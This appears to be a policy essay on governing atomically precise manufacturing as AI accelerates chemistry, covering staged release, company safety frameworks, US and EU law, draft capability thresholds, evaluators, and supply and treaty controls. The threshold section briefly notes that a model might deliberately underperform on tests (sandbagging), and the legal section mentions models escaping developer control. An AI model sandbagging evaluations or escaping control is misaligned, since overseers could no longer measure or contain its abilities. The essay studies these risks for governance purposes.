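CBN's present method happens to include a strong version of this control, because each custom-made tool molecule works only once. A few chemical suppliers could screen orders for such molecules, much as many DNA-synthesis companies already do for dangerous genes. This screening would no longer work once a factory could reload its own tools.

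### Leaks, rivals and impatient patients

Each stage of release adds people who could leak the design or the means of using it. Suppose a developer gives its design files to 30 organisations, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year. The chance of at least one leak is 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. If the organisations can use the design only through the developer's computers, a careless one can lose only its password, which the developer can cancel. Thieves, possibly including a government, would still target the developer's own copy.

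Rivals limit how long the stages can last. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so a plan to release AI help in three six-month stages would become pointless during the first or second stage. Releasing machines in the same stages might work better, because a rival with an equally good model would still have to build the laboratory. The plan would fail if the rival released its machine to everyone at once, unless customers or the law punished it for doing so. The Foresight Institute suggested giving such developers worse access to patents, technology and markets. This could deter a company that wants to sell in rich countries but not a secret military programme.

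The institute also warned that a 99.99% effective ban leaves the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but the same people would ignore the institute's guidelines. The advantage of its approach is that everyone else could build defences.

Medical benefits would be the most sympathetic reason to release nanotechnology quickly. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration, demanding faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The activists had a strong case, since a patient who will die within a year has little to lose by taking a risky drug. A nanofactory would mainly endanger people other than the patient, so the same reasoning supports giving patients the medicines it makes but not the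 nanofactory itself.

That division would probably be practical. If a treatment needed a gram of molecular devices, a tonne of nanofactories at a single guarded site could make a tonne of products a day, enough to treat a million people. Cheap energy would be much harder to provide this way because solar panels for a whole country weigh a great deal. Poor countries might reasonably suspect that a promise to ship products later was a way of keeping the factories.

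The remaining objection is that the first group gets an advantage over everyone else. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full abilities. According to Fortune, it also sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it had both a commercial and a safety interest in whom it chose. This does not show that it chose badly, but outsiders could not check. With APM the advantage would compound. A company that got a self-copying nanofactory a month early might dominate an industry by the end of that month, a much larger gain than the extra flaws a security team can fix with a month's early access to a model.

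### Defenders first

The case for giving defenders access first is still strong in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender's fix protects everyone who installs the update. With a head start of a few weeks, defenders can fix thousands of flaws before attackers have the same tool. Restricting everyone equally would give an advantage to anyone who ignored the restrictions.

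Freitas made a similar argument about APM in 2006. He thought attempts to block research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups that would otherwise have built countermeasures. He noted that even Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had urged people to give up such research, wanted by 2003 to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas also quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed Britain's 1875 law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later hitting London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. This example is weak because the German army paid for those missiles, and the British law did not stop the British government from funding its own.

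The cyber case carries over only in part, because a defence against small weapons would need physical equipment, such as sensors, filters and protective gear, that someone has to make and install wherever people live. Jacobstein wanted a kind of artificial immune system of devices that find and disable hostile replicators. He conceded that a skilled attacker might turn it against its owners, much as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. Joy thought such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. Detectors that only raise an alarm would be a safer start, since a hijacked detector could give false readings but could not attack anyone.

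Others also have to trust the defenders. If a government gets APM first to protect its citizens, it will look to its rivals as if it is arming, and Gubrud's analysis suggests they would rush to catch up. In cybersecurity, the US government could join the first group without causing much alarm, partly because other countries also have capable hackers. The first stage for APM could instead give several governments the same sensors and protective equipment, made at a site they could all inspect, before any of them received a machine. They would have to agree on the site before any of them had a nanofactory to bargain with.

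## Oversight from outside the developer

A developer that stages its own release also decides whether each stage is safe. Outsiders could check that decision through laws, inspectors or agreements between states. No regulator has yet had to deal with APM, so the evidence comes from the wording of existing rules and from how similar checks have worked in other fields.

### What AI companies have promised

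The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not list nanotechnology, but each has a clause that might cover part of APM.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to covering atomically precise manufacturing (APM). It includes a capability threshold for AI systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and APM would fit easily among them. For now, though, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research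 scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

Anthropic chose AI research for its test because ability in that field is easier to measure and could quickly bring on the other dangers. If AI automates its own field before chemistry, which seems likely, the test would give some early warning about atomically precise manufacturing (APM). But it would not show whether anyone was working on APM or how far they had got.

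Anthropic's chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway. Outside review is required when a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

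Anthropic has made one promise that closely fits the fourth premise. If it has a model past that threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise would therefore seldom apply, and when it did, it would probably lapse soon.

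OpenAI applies five criteria before it tracks a danger closely:

- There is a plausible route from the AI ability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm could reach thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI.
- The damage is either immediate or impossible to repair.

APM weapons could meet four of these criteria, but nobody has a test for APM ability. OpenAI studies some dangers that fall short of the criteria, including nuclear and radiological threats, as "research categories", but APM is not among them. The closest existing threshold covers a model that helps an expert create a new biological or chemical threat as serious as the worst pathogens. It might cover a tiny machine that attacked cells, but not a factory that made drones.

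An internal group advises on these decisions, OpenAI's leaders make them, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the clauses may change.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but that threshold concerns help for people with low to medium resources. A company able to build a nanofactory would have far more. Google requires a review of misuse safeguards only before it releases a model to outsiders. It reviews some internal uses for other dangers, such as automated AI research, but a developer following the same rules could use its own model to design a nanofactory without a misuse review. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises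 the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Anthropic addresses misuse by the owner in its recommendations for the whole industry. At the automated-research threshold, it wants developers to show that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. This is the right test for a company that alone holds an APM capability. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if others do not.

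### What the law adds

Company frameworks served as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers also largely adopted the companies' lists of dangers.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This definition would not cover a nanofactory that made new kinds of conventional arms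 for a human owner, however many people died.

The Californian law does require developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, but the same narrow definition applies. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

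The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more open-ended. Companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public safety or society, so a developer that saw its model making real progress on APM would have to assess that too. The developer does the assessment itself and sends it to the Commission's AI Office, which can demand more information and impose fines.

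The code's main gap concerns models that a company keeps secret. The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company that kept an APM-capable model to itself might fall outside the Act. Companies also tend to concentrate on the dangers that regulators name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for the same four dangers.

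| Rule | Clause closest to APM | Main gap | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated research in fields that affect security | Tests only AI research for now | Chief executive and one officer |
| OpenAI | New biological or chemical threats | Other kinds of weapon | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Well-resourced users, including the developer | Internal governance bodies |
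| California | Expert help with the same four kinds of weapon | Other weapons made for a human owner | The developer, which the state can fine for breaking its own framework |
| EU code | Duty to look for other risks to society | Models that never leave the laboratory | The developer, with checks by the AI Office |

### What an APM threshold could measure

Companies or regulators could close part of this gap by writing a capability threshold for APM. It might be based on the obstacles described earlier. The levels below are a draft, and each is harder to reach than the one before.

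| What the AI system can do | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Predict the results of new mechanosynthesis experiments better than leading specialists | Tell the regulator, and watch for customers who combine several unusual requests |
| Design a new tool molecule that works in the laboratory, without people choosing the chemistry | Give detailed help only to identified customers, and guard the model against theft |
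| Design a tool that reloads and works thousands of times, or tools that build a three-dimensional part | Require outside review before the work continues |
| Design a system that can make most of its own parts | Halt until an outside body approves |

Testers could run the prediction test on a computer, but they would need experimental results that were not in the model's training data. CBN's published results would be unsuitable because they may be in that data. A regulator would have to buy or commission new experiments and keep the results secret until the test.

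The design tests need a working laboratory, and failures in them prove little. If a model designs ten tool molecules and none works, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to be confident that the rate was below 1%. Chemists might need weeks to make each molecule, and a dirty surface could make a good design fail.

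Testing a model can advance the technology the test is meant to control, because testers who prove that the model can design a reusable tool then have that tool. A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than in real use. OpenAI already lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as a research category.

General measures of AI ability would be cheaper, but they reveal little about a model's ability in chemistry. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before any model passes one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist has conceded that laboratories' figures are hard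 to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity limits would also fail to flag an otherwise ordinary model that became good at mechanosynthesis by training on one laboratory's private data.

A threshold could instead depend on physical results, such as the first reusable tool or the first machine to make one of its own parts. These are much easier to recognise, and the rule would apply whether or not AI did the work. The warning would come later, though, and the law would have to require private laboratories to report such results.

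### Evaluators and safety cases

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had inside access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei wants the law to guarantee evaluators "employee-like access", as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

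For APM, embedded evaluators would be most useful for noticing that a programme existed. They could see a company hiring chemists, buying vacuum chambers and giving its AI systems extensive computing time for molecular design. A regulator who relied on published results would miss this. But the proposals concern AI companies, so evaluators would not be present at a chemistry firm that rented a model. Evaluators who specialise in cyberattacks or biology might also fail to recognise an important result in mechanosynthesis.

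The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The agency pays them and limits how long they stay at one site, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access are in a much weaker position.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and operators had to satisfy a regulator. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as a new part of the company's process. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a board committee of the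 OpenAI Foundation, so the company still judges its own safety cases.

A safety case can also be badly wrong. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for decades. The builders of a nanofactory would have no operating record to give them false confidence or to learn from.

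Amodei wants companies to assess risks before they train advanced models. This is sensible for dangers inside the company, such as a model escaping during training. For APM, a company assessing risks that early would have to predict abilities that nobody had yet seen. Regulators could ask for a second assessment before anyone switches on a machine that can copy itself. By then, an outside engineer could check the machine's location, power supply and feedstock.

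### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord.

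Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its word could endanger the public, InfoCom reports. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to promises. If each of the six has an independent 90% chance of keeping its commitments for a year, the chance that all of them do is 53%. The auditors would also have little reason to ask about APM if they mainly check companies against the companies' own rules, which do not mention it.

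A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned another exchange by November. A channel like this could ease the fear Gubrud described, in which each government suspects that the other has already started on nanofactories. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. But neither government will believe for long that the other has no nanofactory programme unless it can inspect the other's laboratories, and so far the two have agreed mainly to talk.

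### Slowing the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants Congress to require:

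- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors
- safety standards that companies must meet before they advance further

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research, and has postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. A 90-day wait for each new model would add about a year over four generations and two years over eight. A 14-day wait would add only eight weeks over four generations.

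The waiting period would slow APM only indirectly. A company could not use its newest model for AI research during the wait, but it could use it for molecular design immediately. Only the fifth rule could stop that, and only if the safety standards covered APM.

Even so, a short slowdown could help governance a lot. In the earlier illustration, a law made at the EU's pace took effect about seven weeks after an AI-assisted APM programme finished. If a slowdown delayed the programme's start by one year and lawmakers began at once, the law would take effect about ten months before the programme finished. With a two-year delay, it would take effect almost two years before. The slowdown would gain almost nothing if lawmakers didn't use the extra time.

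Congress had passed none of this by December 2026. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's appeal got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that federal legislation had largely stalled but could change course when Democrats take control of both houses in January. The White House may still resist.

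Critics who want stricter rules say slowing down is not enough. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency, Common Dreams reports. The pause would probably delay APM, but the permanent ban might not cover the AI used to develop it, because a system that was excellent at chemistry and mediocre at everything else might not count as superintelligent.

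According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it. His complaint about incumbents is weaker for APM, because even a start-up exempt from the rules would need an expensive laboratory. His concern about officials applies more strongly, since a government that could block everyone else's nanofactory might be tempted to keep one for itself.

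Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies have a big enough lead to be careful. This could work while the lead lasts. But if Chinese leaders believe that the United States is using safety to stay ahead, they will have less reason to accept limits of their own, and APM would eventually need limits that both countries accept.

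### Microscopes, molecules and DNA

Governments could also control the physical things that an APM programme needs. This would work no matter who owned the AI model, even if a customer ran a copy that its developer could no longer switch off.

On the soft path, most laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. This screening remains largely voluntary, and the risk of biological weapons is reason enough to make it compulsory. But it would rarely detect APM work, because a protein designed to hold a reactive molecule in place need not resemble any pathogen or toxin and would look to the supplier like an industrial enzyme.

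The equipment for the mechanosynthesis route is more unusual. Only a few companies sell microscopes that work in ultra-high vacuum at 4 K, and they could report their sales. But many university laboratories already have such instruments, and skilled physicists can build their own. Export controls work much better when there is one supplier. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the export licence for one that a Chinese firm had ordered, and the firm had nowhere else to buy it.

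Custom tool molecules are a better target for oversight than helium for now, though a well-equipped chemist could make them without a supplier. Helium comes from relatively few countries, so controlling it would be useful if mechanosynthesis always needed cooling to 4 K. But CBN's silicon-removal tool already works at 77 K, where cheap liquid nitrogen is enough.

The number of probes a buyer orders may be better evidence of their purpose than the type of probe. A physicist needs only one or a few to study a surface, while someone who orders thousands of independently controlled probes probably wants to manufacture something. Suppliers could report orders above a set number without burdening ordinary research, although a company that built its own probe chips could avoid the rule.

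### How far the weapons conventions reach

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of any origin or method of production if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. A toxin made in a nanofactory for use as a weapon is therefore already illegal. Member states have also agreed that the ban covers artificially created agents. A self-copying machine made of diamond would be a harder case because it is not obviously biological, and Altmann noted similar doubt about whether it would count as chemical.

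Most of the weapons that worried Open Philanthropy fall outside both conventions. States can legally make drones and guns, and a nanofactory is not itself a weapon. Nuclear agreements cover enrichment equipment, but they depend on inspectors finding it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who visit civilian plants as well as military ones. Member states generally have to declare plants that synthesise more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year. A tonne of nanofactories making a tonne of products a day would pass that threshold in under seven months. But governments wrote the rule for chemicals that have a name and a structural formula, so it may not cover a diamond gear. Member states could extend it to any site that makes products by mechanosynthesis, and could do so before such a site exists, when no industry would lobby against it.

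### Licences, agencies and joint projects

A licensing system would make it illegal to build or run certain machines without approval. For APM, the most important licence would cover machines that can make most of their own parts, since a machine that cannot copy itself is much easier to recall. Regulators could approve individual products more quickly.

Licensing depends on officials who understand what they are approving, and most of the world's specialists in mechanosynthesis would probably work for the applicants. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government could rely less on applicants' experts by paying for its own small mechanosynthesis laboratory now. The laboratory could start by repeating CBN's experiments, which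 would also settle a major doubt about the first premise.

Delaying a new drug can protect patients or harm them. American regulators kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s, which spared thousands of children from birth defects. Similar caution later delayed beta blockers, heart drugs that European doctors were already using. Regulators have a reason to be too slow, because patients harmed by a bad drug are usually easier to identify than patients who die waiting for a good one. This bias toward delay matters less for a self-copying machine, because the worst mistake would do far more harm than one bad drug.

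National licences would not bind other countries, so some APM writers have wanted an international agency. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Iraq was under its inspection in the 1980s and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. APM would be harder to inspect, because its machines would be made mostly of carbon, a common element. A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure.

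A joint international project would avoid some of this by putting the first nanofactory in a laboratory that several governments run together. It would also remove the unilateralist's curse among its members, because they would decide together. But joint projects are slow. American and Soviet leaders endorsed an international fusion reactor in 1985. The partners in the resulting project, ITER, signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished. If a private company could develop APM in five years, it would finish long before a project like that.

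A joint project would also concentrate power in a single APM laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. The project's members could limit the danger by giving each government a veto over self-copying machines but not over medicines or solar cells, which one hostile member could otherwise withhold from everyone.

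### Which technology should come first

Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 that governments should speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, a policy he calls differential technological development. It requires only influencing the order in which technologies arrive, not stopping any of them permanently.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that if people must eventually face both superintelligent AI and nanotechnology, it is better to get AI first, because it could help them manage nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe. For example, if AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk, facing nanotechnology and then AI gives a total risk of 14.5%. If AI comes first, and a successful AI then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 10%.

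Gubrud wanted the opposite order because his worst case was APM arriving after advanced AI. The disagreement is about whether AI would help defenders before it helped the builders of nanofactories. In the example, developing AI first reduces the total risk only if AI makes nanotechnology safer. If AI tripled the 5% risk by speeding up an arms race, the total risk with AI first would be 23.5%, much higher than with the other order.

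Bostrom's order now looks far more likely, since AI is advancing much faster than APM. This leaves AI companies and governments some control over what the AI does first. They could have it design sensors, filters and inspection methods before tools and nanofactories, which both writers' reasoning supports. But a sensor that can recognise a molecular machine may need some of the same chemistry as the machine, so a programme that began with defence would need the same outside inspectors as one that did not.
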